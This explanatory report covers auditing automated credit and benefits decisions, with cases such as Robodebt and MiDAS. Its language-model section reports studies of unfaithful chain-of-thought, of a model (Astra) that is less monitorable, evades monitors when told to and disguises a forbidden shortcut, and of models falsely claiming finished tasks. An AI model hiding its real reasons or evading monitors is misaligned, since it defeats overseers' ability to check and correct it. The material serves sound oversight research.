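| Decided automatically, no allowance for age | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Reviewed by a person, no allowance | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Decided automatically, allowance of 1% of the acceptable rate per period | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
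| Decided automatically, allowance of 2.5% per period | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated decisions. More audits provide more evidence for automating decisions, but they also add to the cases people review. In a separate comparison on the online payments, people reviewed 27.0% of cases at an audit rate of 5%, which provided too little evidence to automate more. They reviewed 23.2% at an audit rate of 10%, and 37.6% at 30%, when audits took up most of the time.

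The headline rates of 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% all assume that the risk had not changed since the audits, which the proof shows nobody can check. Even a small allowance for change removes much of the automation. (A period is a day for the online payments and an hour for the card payments, so the columns aren't comparable.) Leaving the allowance out is dangerous if the risk is rising. In a simulation where the true risk was slightly above the acceptable rate, the procedure wrongly permitted automation in at most 4% of trials with the correct allowance. Under the worst settings, it did so in up to 61% of trials with half the allowance and in nearly all trials with none.

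The experiments don't show that the procedure is better than a simpler one, in which Deng set the thresholds once from early audits and kept them fixed. With fixed thresholds, fraud among the approved transactions stayed below the acceptable rate in all three datasets, and in two of them people had less to review than with the full procedure. Deng also simulated both the audits and the delays, so the study didn't test the procedure under the conditions of a real fraud department. The study's lasting contribution is its proof, and the rule that old evidence should count for less.

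This rule is strict for the lender. Suppose the lender can judge a loan only after 24 months and pools a year of loans, so its evidence is 29.5 months old on average. If it accepts a default rate of up to 5% and its upper limit for the past rate is 4%, the rate can rise by only one percentage point over those 29.5 months. That is 0.034 points a month, or about 0.4 a year. A recession could easily cause a larger increase.

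### What counts as a wrong refusal?

Waiting doesn't help with refusals, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, since the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. The lender could approve a random sample of the applicants the model had refused. If it approved 300 and 30% of them defaulted, at an average loss of €2,000, the experiment would cost €180,000 and leave 90 people with debts they couldn't pay. The lender could limit the experiment to applicants just below the threshold, but it would then learn little about those with lower scores.

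Repayment wouldn't show whether an individual decision was correct anyway. At the costs assumed earlier, the lender should approve only applicants with at least an 83% chance of repaying. Under that rule, the lender is right to refuse an applicant with a 75% chance, even though three out of four such applicants would repay.

An audit therefore needs a standard that a reviewer can apply now. The lender could ask whether the facts were right, whether the program followed the lending policy, and whether a competent officer with the correct facts would also have refused. Ana's refusal fails on the facts, because the income on record was wrong. A reviewer using this standard can't tell whether the policy turns away people who would repay, so a clean audit supports only the claim that the lender applied its policy correctly.

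The health inspectors likewise asked whether each denied request met Medicare's rules, not whether the patient would have recovered faster. Specialists in billing rules checked every case, and a doctor examined those that depended on medical need. The denial normally stood if the doctor thought the treatment unnecessary, but if the doctor thought it necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree. Because it took more steps to find an insurer wrong than right, the 13.3% estimate is probably conservative. A lender should set such rules before the audit and have reviewers record their own answers before they see the model's.

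### Appeals and complaints

Appeals save auditors work, since applicants choose the cases and supply the evidence. But people tend to appeal when they expect to win, so the appealed cases aren't a random sample. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health research organisation KFF, found that patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed. Because of how cases are selected, we can't conclude that 80.7% of all denials were mistakes. Counting only the reversals, about 9% of all denials, would also be wrong, because it treats every denial without an appeal as correct.

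HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers a more recent case, denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care, reports that patients and providers appealed 18% of those denials and that insurers reversed 95% of the decisions appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, then judging from the appeals data alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 99%, if they were all wrong.

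The random sample from 2019 gives an idea of what appeals miss. Insurers denied an estimated 1,631 requests that met Medicare's rules. Within three months, they had reversed only 343 of these denials, either on appeal or after finding their own mistake, which left about four out of five in place.

A reversal doesn't prove a mistake either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. The result can also depend on who hears the appeal. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* gives reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation that range from 14% to 86% across insurers.

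Complaints to the lender would be skewed in the same way, towards people who can tell that something is wrong and have the time and confidence to object. Nobody complains about a loan that the lender should have refused. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries, where no reports from 99% of a population are much stronger evidence than no reports from 10%. If 2% of the people who receive a false reason complain, the lender could send nearly 150 false notices and still have a 5% chance of receiving no complaints.

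The lender can't know that the figure is 2% unless it runs a random audit and checks how many of the people with errors had complained. Complaints are still worth reading, because a single well-founded one proves that a fault exists, and that fault may be too rare for a sample of practical size to catch.

### Auditing the notice as well as the decision

An audit that finds no errors in 300 decisions doesn't show whether their explanations are accurate, since a correct refusal like Ben's can come with a false notice. A decision and its explanation can also both be wrong. One insurer in the 2019 sample denied an 82-year-old a bladder injection for lack of information about earlier treatment, though it already had those records.

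The lender should therefore estimate one error rate for decisions and another for explanations. To check a decision, a reviewer needs facts from outside the system, such as payslips. To check an explanation, the reviewer needs the decision record and the model, even if the inputs were wrong. A program can run the replacement test on every notice, so people should concentrate on what the program can't judge, such as whether its list of phrases is correct and whether an applicant could understand the reason.

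Refusal notices also need their own sample. If the lender refuses 40% of applicants, 300 random decisions include only about 120 refusal notices. If none of those is false, the error rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or 200 false notices a day. To lower that limit to 1%, the lender must check 300 refusals and find no false notices.

Checking far fewer decisions would have exposed the swapped labels. If income was the main reason in 45% of refusals and missed payments in 15%, the swap put a false first reason on 60% of notices. A reviewer who compared five random notices with their stored contributions would have a 99% chance of finding at least one false reason.

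## What changes when a language model makes or reviews the decision?

A reviewer can catch the swapped labels because the lender stores contributions to compare with the notice. A *language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives, normally produces no such numbers. Suppose the lender gives a language model Ana's whole application, including a letter about her change of job, and asks for a decision and a reason. The model produces a refusal, with the reason that her income is too low and her employment too recent. This reads better than a reason code, but the lender has no calculation to check it against.

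### Three places to look for a reason

The model writes a reason like this after its answer, using the application, the lender's instructions and the answer it has to justify. A different model given Ana's application and the word "refused" could write an equally convincing letter, although it had no part in the decision. A plausible letter is therefore very weak evidence of what caused the refusal. The letter is still useful because a program can check its claims. If the stated reason is a minimum of 12 months in the job, but the model approved 300 people with less than that yesterday, the reason is false or incomplete.

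The *chain of thought* is the text a model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. It can affect the answer, because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. It can also contain something the final letter leaves out, such as a remark about the applicant's neighbourhood. But a model can do a lot of work without writing it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of competition mathematics without a chain of thought. Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, could solve about half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve about half of those that take a person 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Lending is a different task from mathematics, but a model with this ability may not need to write anything before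 it refuses a loan.

A lender that rents a model may also see only a summary of its chain of thought. AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks.

The remaining option is to monitor the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it calculates as it processes text. An engineer can record them for a few thousand cases in which some fact is known, such as whether the applicant is over 60, and fit a simple weighted formula that predicts the fact from the activations. This formula, called a *probe*, can then run on every decision and raise an alarm without relying on anything the model writes.

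A probe that detects age shows that the information is present in the model, as expected if the application includes a date of birth. To find out whether age affected the decision, the engineer has to alter that part of the model's internal activity and see whether the decision changes. The result can depend heavily on how the engineer does this. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a companion study in which 73.2% of pairs of defensible analyses reached opposite conclusions about a claim concerning a model's internal workings. OpenAI names activation monitoring as one possible alternative to reading the chain of thought, but a lender would need access to the model's internals, which providers of rented models rarely give.

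### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Researchers usually test this by planting a reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common version of this test and runs it on three small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B).

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the program records its chain of thought and its answer.
2. The program picks one of the other options at random.
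3. It asks the question again, with a sentence in front saying that a Stanford professor thinks that option is the answer.
4. It keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.
5. It checks whether the new chain of thought acknowledges the professor's influence.

If the model switches answers and its reasoning cites only the merits of the new one, that reasoning has probably left out the real reason. Searching for the word "professor" is not enough because, according to the paper, a model may mention a hint while checking its finished answer even if the hint did not influence its reasoning.

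Some answers also switch by chance. Suppose 150 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option and 60 of those 150 chains of thought mention the hint, a raw disclosure rate of 40%. Suppose also that repeated runs without a hint suggest that 30 of the 150 would have switched anyway. Among the 120 answers that the hint changed, the disclosure rate could be anywhere from 25%, if all 30 chance switches mentioned the hint, to 50%, if none did.

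*Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who planted cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues systematically influenced models whose explanations never mentioned them. A later study tested three models trained to reason at length, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and found their explanations substantially more faithful than those of models without that training. The study used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, which invited the model to agree with the user.

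*Lie to Me* also describes work on Claude models in which other researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same after they delete half the reasoning, the model didn't need that half. The results varied with the model and the task, so a lender can't apply a faithfulness score from science questions to loan refusals. It can test the model on its own cases, for example by adding "the branch manager doubts this applicant" to 1,000 old applications and counting how many decisions change and how many explanations mention the manager.

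### Predicting behaviour from the chain of thought

A chain of thought can leave out part of a model's reasoning and still show a reader what the model is about to do. Researchers call this property *monitorability*. To measure it, they give the chain of thought to a *monitor*, usually a second language model, and ask it a question about the first model's behaviour whose answer they already know. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six such tests, from three families, on 12 models, without showing the monitor the first model's final answer.

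- In intervention tests, the monitor has to detect whether a planted influence, such as a hint, affected the answer.
- In process tests, it has to identify the steps the model took, such as which theorems it applied.
- In outcome tests, it has to predict a property of the answer, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task when it lacked the necessary information.

OpenAI used tests from the same suite to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored the monitor with a measure called g-mean². Apart from a correction for noise, this amounts to

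score = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that always raises an alarm detects every influenced answer but scores 0 because it clears none of the others.

A monitor may get a high score even when the chain of thought helps it little. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) therefore compares the monitor with one that sees only the prompt. If a monitor can predict 88% of the lender's decisions from the applications alone and 91% when it also reads the reasoning, the reasoning has added three percentage points.

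On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor for both models. When it saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most text lengths, although the gap narrowed for longer texts. It also generally did worse on Astra when it saw everything the model had produced. When it saw only actions and final outputs, it did better on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a planted hint.

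Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. This matters for a lender because a model may write little when making a routine credit decision. Two tests showed a decline even when the chains of thought were longer. In these tests, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought contained what looked like an independent justification. A reviewer who read only the text would not have noticed anything missing.

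Some differences between the models' scores reflect the monitor more than the models. OpenAI's staff read the cases behind several scores and found that the monitor and the grader had sometimes counted different things as violations. One gap in Astra's favour depended mainly on two cases in which the monitor had misread Sol's long reasoning. OpenAI publishes results for outcome tests with as few as three positive cases, where a single miss lowers the detection rate from 100% to 67%.

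OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI still released the model because, in other tests, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests two simpler warning signs: a person cannot follow the text, or the text leaves out reasoning needed to reach the answer. AISI found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models, though generally still understandable. Future models may write out less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's "looped" design, in which the model repeats internal calculations before it writes. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until the reasoning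 was completely opaque. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already called for research into which designs would make reasoning harder to monitor. A lender that relies on reading the chain of thought should repeat its tests before it adopts a new model, because a more capable one may be harder to monitor.

### Why did the agent refuse the refund?

An *agent* is a language model that works in steps, for example by searching files, running other programs and sending messages. Suppose the lender uses one to handle refunds of its €60 arrangement fee. Eva cancels her loan after 20 days and asks for the fee back. The agent chooses a greeting and searches for the refund policy. The search returns an old policy that allowed refunds within 14 days, so the agent refuses, although the current policy allows 30.

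Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading the transcript, even when the cause seems obvious, as the old policy does here. They recommend restoring the agent to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting it continue. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, lists five possible changes. An engineer can let the agent repeat a step, force it to take a different action, replace what a tool returned, edit the instructions and messages it has seen, or switch to another model.

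Here the engineer replaces the old policy with the current one and reruns the decision. Suppose the agent follows whichever policy it finds nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite. It would refuse Eva in about 90 of 100 reruns with the old policy and about 10 of 100 with the current one.

effect of the policy = 10% − 90% = −80 percentage points

The 95% margin of error is about eight points either way, so the old policy clearly made a refusal much more likely.

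One rerun of each version could have misled the engineer. The agent approves the refund in one out of ten reruns even if nothing changes. An engineer who made five irrelevant changes, such as rewording the greeting, and reran the decision once after each would have a 41% chance of seeing at least one approval and blaming an irrelevant detail. *CausalFlow* (2026) can make this error because it treats a step as responsible if any one of several replacements turns failure into success.

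Engineers can reduce the variation by setting a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, but this doesn't always remove it. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 responses to the same prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and began to diverge at the next. They diverged because the server's calculations changed slightly with the number of other requests it was handling. Software designed to avoid this produced the same text all 1,000 times.

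Repeating the runs doesn't solve every problem. Suppose the engineer doesn't suspect the policy and lets the agent repeat each step in turn. The search returns the old policy half the time.

| Step repeated | Refusals if later steps make new random choices | Refusals if later steps keep their original random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a greeting | 50% | 100% |
| Searching for the policy | 50% | 50% |
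| Making the decision | 90% | 90% |

In the middle column, the greeting seems to matter as much as the search, because repeating the greeting makes the agent search again. Mahale proves that the same thing happens on every run of a similar four-step chain, so more reruns wouldn't help. In Mahale's remedy, shown in the right-hand column, each later step reacts to the change but uses the same random numbers as before, so a new greeting has no effect.

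Shah keeps the middle column and blames the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. For Eva's refusal, that step is the decision, whereas Mahale's method points to the search because it has the largest effect. On Mahale's chain, the two methods gave different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Both results are defensible, since Shah's rule finds the last point at which the outcome could still change and Mahale's finds the step that made the most difference. A lender that wants to avoid more wrong refusals needs to know about the search's effect.

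An effect of zero doesn't prove that a step was harmless. Suppose the fee is refunded in two payments of €30. The accounts program makes one whenever the search returns the current policy, and the agent controls the other. On the one run in ten in which the agent does the opposite of what the policy says, changing the policy stops one payment and triggers the other, so the total stays the same. Mahale's method then gives the search an effect of zero, although the search determined both payments. The engineer could find the search's direct effect by changing the policy while keeping the agent's original action fixed. Repeating a step also shows nothing if the step always gives the same result, so the engineer has to force a different one.

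Two steps can also jointly cause a wrong decision. Suppose the agent refuses Eva a refund only when it both finds the old policy and misreads her cancellation date. Correcting either mistake gets her the refund, so each appears fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant step, the method assigned them shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The total was 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

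All these methods depend on restoring the agent accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this at 24 points in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at nine of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The task's final result was the same throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the fault. An engineer should therefore first rerun Eva's case unchanged and compare each step with the original.

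To make reruns possible, an agent's decision record must contain more than the lender's other records. Mahale's specification includes the result each tool returned and when, the software and hardware that ran the model, and a key from which a program can recreate each random draw. Engineers can easily add the key when they design the system, but nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. The specification also requires each tool to declare whether it has effects outside the system, so that rerunning the decision 100 times doesn't send Eva a letter each time.

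The evidence for these methods comes from small artificial examples. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether ordinary logs identify the steps that caused a decision, but had no live regulated system to run it on. Shah used simulated tools. Rerunning is still much better evidence than the agent's own account, but the lender should test it on agents with deliberately planted faults before relying on the results.

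### A second model as reviewer

The lender could ask another language model to read each application, decision and explanation and report anything wrong. It would read all 20,000 cases a day, and unlike a random audit, it could catch a fault that affects only two of them. However, its verdict is also fluent text and has the same weakness as the explanation it judges.

Models have done badly at the hardest version of this job, reading the transcript of a failed agent and naming the step that caused the failure. Shah puts the best accuracy on a benchmark called Who&When at about 14%. Mahale distrusts the benchmark's headline figure because it averages four different test settings. Choosing one step from a long transcript is harder than passing or failing a notice, so the lender's reviewer might do much better. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger successor, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs.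 Its creators inserted an error into each successful run and kept only the runs that failed as a result, so they know which step caused each failure.

Agreement with people depends on the task and on who is judging. In a small sample, a human annotator confirmed only about 30% of the choices made by the model that sorted platforms' policies. Two models may also disagree with each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 studies of agent failures. One counted 22 that changed an agent's history or state during a run, while the other applied a stricter standard and counted 13. In another check, of 50 sampled cases, a model agreed with every label that a set of rules had assigned, but it could see those labels when it answered, so its agreement is little evidence of how it would have judged the cases on its own.

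The way a case is presented also affects the verdict. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments in which models received the same false claim either as their own earlier thought or as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from elsewhere. The lender shouldn't ask a model to review its own decision in the same conversation, and should present the decision as another system's work. OpenAI's monitor sometimes missed a forbidden shortcut in a programming task when Astra described it as ordinary code organisation. It also raised false alarms when GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained suspicious-looking tricks that Sol had tried and then reversed.

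The lender can test for other biases by changing how a case looks without changing its facts. It can state the same reason in two sentences and then in ten, swap the order of two explanations, or replace the applicant's name. If the reviewer's verdict changes more often than it does in repeated runs of an identical case, the presentation is influencing the verdict.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

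Adding a second reviewer seems an easy way to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

If both reviewers miss exactly the same faults, the share missed is 10% and the second reviewer adds nothing. With 200 wrong decisions a day, that means 20 undetected errors instead of two.

Real reviewers are likely to fall somewhere in between, and the lender can find out where by planting faults. Suppose it gives both reviewers the same 400 faulty cases, and each misses 40, including 16 that both miss. Together they miss 4%, which would be eight of the day's 200 errors. That is better than one reviewer alone, but four times the rate the lender would calculate if it assumed that the reviewers' misses were independent. The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each flags 2% of the 19,800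 correct decisions, independently of the other, staff receive 784 correct decisions instead of 396.

Two models may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text or because one company trained both. Buying the second reviewer from a different company may help, but it won't correct an error in evidence that both reviewers use. Two excellent reviewers from different companies would both approve Ana's refusal if they relied on the credit bureau's incorrect figure of $2,000. A simple program that compares that figure with her payslips would find the error. A check that uses different evidence or a different method, such as replacing inputs and rerunning the model, will often help the lender more than another opinion on the same file.

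### What people have to check about the reviewer

A model reviewer reduces the number of cases people read, but people still have to estimate how many faults it misses. To do this, they need a random sample that includes cases the reviewer passed. At least two people should judge some of the same cases independently. If experienced loan officers agree with each other on only 85% of notices, a reviewer that agrees with one of them on 85% may be doing as well as another officer would. The officers' disagreement may also mean that the lender needs to write a clearer standard.

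Raw agreement is a misleading target when faults are rare. Suppose people judge 1,000 notices and find 50 false ones. The model flags 40 notices, of which 30 are false. Its judgments match theirs on 970 notices, or 97%, but a model that passed every notice would match on 95%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

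People flag 5% of notices and the model flags 4%, so by chance both would flag 0.2% and both would pass 91.2%, for an expected agreement of 91.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.914) ÷ (1 − 0.914), or 0.65. For the model that passed everything, kappa is 0. The lender should also look at the errors themselves, because the model with 97% agreement missed 20 of the 50 false notices. With only 50 false notices in the sample, the true share that the model catches could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

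Judging 1,000 notices at five minutes each takes 83 hours, most of it spent on notices with nothing wrong. Planted faults provide more information per hour because the lender already knows the answer. They should include real past errors, such as Ben's, and errors hidden behind a persuasive explanation. But planted faults can't show how common real faults are, and they may be easier to spot than real ones, so the lender still needs the random sample.

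The results apply only to the tested version of the reviewer, with the same instructions and access to evidence. If the provider updates the model or an engineer rewrites its instructions, the lender should retest the reviewer on a fixed set of cases that people have already judged. It should withhold some of those cases from the engineers who write the instructions, because otherwise they may tune the reviewer to pass the test without improving it on new cases.

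## What should follow an alarm, and what happened when nothing did?

An alarm helps applicants only if somebody acts on it. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring, auditing and documenting deployed models, and found that the tools rarely link what a monitor detects to a person accountable for it. (Their two screeners often disagreed about which studies to include, so another team might have reviewed a somewhat different set.) The lender should therefore decide in advance who will act on an alarm and how quickly.

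### An income figure in the wrong unit

Suppose that on Tuesday the payroll company that supplies income data for 400 applicants a day starts sending weekly pay instead of monthly pay. Farid earns $3,900 a month, has been in his job for 40 months and has missed one payment, so he should score 676. The program receives $900, gives him 556 and refuses him for insufficient income. The refusal notice passes the fidelity test even though the income figure is wrong, because replacing $900 with the average income raises his score by 84 points.

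Across all 20,000 applicants, the average contribution of income falls by less than two points, below the lender's five-point limit. Among the payroll company's 400 applicants, it falls by about 92 points if they earn $3,000 on average. The monitor for that supplier raises an alarm at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, and the lender follows a plan like this one.

| Step | Owner | Time limit | What happens here |
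|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Engineer on call | One hour | Typical income from this supplier is 23% of last week's, which matches 12 ÷ 52 |
| Limit the affected decisions | Engineer on call | 15 minutes more | The engineer stops automatic decisions that use this supplier's data |
| Fall back | Head of lending | Same day | Loan officers decide these applications from payslips |
| Find past cases | Data engineer | Two working days | The engineer searches the decision records and reruns the model |
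| Correct them | Head of lending | Five working days | The lender reopens wrong refusals and replaces wrong notices |
| Tell the people affected | Complaints manager | Same five days | Each person gets a letter with the error, the new result and a way to claim losses |

The engineer needs the authority to stop these decisions without first waking a manager for approval. Returning to an earlier version of the model, the usual fallback, works when a new model caused the fault, but here the earlier version would receive the same $900. Multiplying every figure by 52 ÷ 12 would convert weekly pay to monthly, but some employers may still be sending monthly pay, and their figures would become too high. Loan officers should therefore decide the cases until someone has checked which employers send which. At 400 cases a day, this takes 33 hours of staff time daily.

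The audit trail records the lender's own changes, but this change happened at another company, so the data engineer has to search backwards for the first weekly figure. That figure may be older than the alarm if the payroll company tried the new format on a few employers first. The search works because each decision record includes the source of each input. If the lender had kept only the 9 that the model received, nobody could tell Farid from an applicant who really earns $900 a month.

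Suppose the search finds 430 decisions. The engineer reruns them with corrected incomes and the model version that made them.

| Original result | Corrected result | People | What the lender should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Approved | 20 | Add the correct income to the record |
| Refused | Approved | 238 | Offer the loan and ask about losses |
| Refused | Refused | 172 | Send a new notice if the main reasons have changed |

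Some of the 238 will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, so an offer alone may not put them back where they were. The 172 are easy to overlook because their results stay the same, but an applicant whose notice cites her income when her real problem is missed payments may spend months fixing the wrong thing.

The opposite error would be harder to repair. If the payroll company had sent yearly pay figures, the model would have approved nearly everyone. The lender would have paid out loans that some borrowers couldn't afford, and few of them would have complained.

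### When should the system stop by itself?

The engineer has an hour to confirm the alarm, and the program can either keep deciding during that hour or stop. Stopping sends about 17 applications to loan officers, which costs €83. If the fault is real, continuing produces about nine wrong refusals, which cost about €3,700 at the earlier figure of €400 each. An automatic stop is worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 44 is real.

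The lender needs seven reviewers to check 516 flagged cases and 100 random ones a day. If it stopped the whole system and had those reviewers decide loans instead, they would get through 672 applications in a day and leave more than 19,000 waiting. Clearing that one day's backlog would take them about four weeks. The lender should therefore reserve a full stop for faults that could affect anyone, such as a model file that doesn't match its recorded hash, or a program that has stopped writing records. If there is a weak statistical alarm about all applicants, a person should investigate before the lender stops the system.

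The harm from stopping automated decisions also depends on what happens to people in the meantime. Someone who urgently needs a loan suffers if the lender stops making decisions. If a benefits agency stops cancelling payments automatically, recipients keep their money, and the agency bears the cost of any payment it should have ended. Such an agency has good reason to stop at the first serious doubt, but agencies in Australia and Michigan carried on for years.

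### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied on *income averaging*. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose Grace earns $13,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work, then studies for 16 fortnights on benefits and correctly reports no earnings. The program averages her income over all 26 fortnights, which gives $500 per fortnight. It then treats her as having failed to report $500 in each of the 16 fortnights and bills her for benefits she was entitled to. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry explains in The Conversation that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the tax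 year and the academic year don't coincide.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. According to a passage of its report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years. Sources differ on how many people were harmed. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a political statement, refers to more than 500,000 victims without defining who counts as one.

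The Royal Commission's summary gives no error rate. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, which gave people relief but did not establish how many of them had been overpaid.

The scheme already faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions several official inquiries and numerous tribunal rulings against averaging. According to The Canberra Times, the rulings had so little effect because the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as the Royal Commission put it. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, but the department didn't appeal. A ruling could help the person who had brought the case while the department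 kept sending bills to everyone else.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, four and a half years after the pilot began. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year. The Royal Commission found that outside bodies, including the tribunal and the national ombudsman, had not hindered the scheme.

Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make someone responsible for these warnings. Officials would have to bring important tribunal rulings to the head of the department, and a public body would audit automated decisions. Staff would generally have to stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, which limits the harm before the dispute is settled.

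### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find fraud and set penalties. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to operate without human oversight. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

One of its rules contained the same mistake as Robodebt, but averaged income over a shorter period. The agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight appeared to have worked throughout. The program asked for the money back and also determined that the person had committed fraud.

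The agency re-examined more than 20,000 fully automated cases in 2016. That December, Michigan Public reported that a state review of some of the flagged cases had found the system wrong 93% of the time. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 further cases, in which staff had some involvement. Reviewers had finished 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. If each rate held for all cases of its kind, more than 30,000 of roughly 50,000 fraud findings were wrong.

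| Why the agency reversed a finding | Share of the 6,872 reversals |
|---|---|
| It had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| It contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision and was on file | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| The state's hearing system had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Appeals hardly appear in this list, although the list may leave out people who had already won. In 7.5% of reversals, the agency already had the correction in its files, but nobody had connected it with the decision. In another 5%, the finding was of fraud without an overpayment, which is contradictory because benefit fraud requires one. A program could have checked for both problems.

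The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the averaging, and a member of Congress used the 93% figure to demand a review of every automated case. The agency's statement doesn't cover which warnings its managers saw while the program was running, so the reason they didn't act sooner is less clear than with Robodebt. The reversals show that the agency could measure the error rate, but by the time it did, the penalties were up to three years old.

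### A law that changed while the program stayed the same

Australia had another failure soon after Robodebt. People on unemployment benefits there have to complete tasks such as attending appointments. Until April 2022, the law required the government to reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who persistently failed to do so without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in each case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that nobody changed the software. An employee decided whether the excuse was reasonable and recorded the failure, and the system then cancelled the payment at once.

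The software made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. Each lost at least four weeks of income. The employment department responded slowly at every step.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The law changes |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem while advising on something else |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | It pauses these cancellations |
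| 24 September 2024 | It pauses a second kind, after 45 more people have lost payments that way |
| 27 November 2024 | It informs the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | Its head publicly announces the pause |
| 5 June 2025 | It contacts the people affected to begin compensating them |

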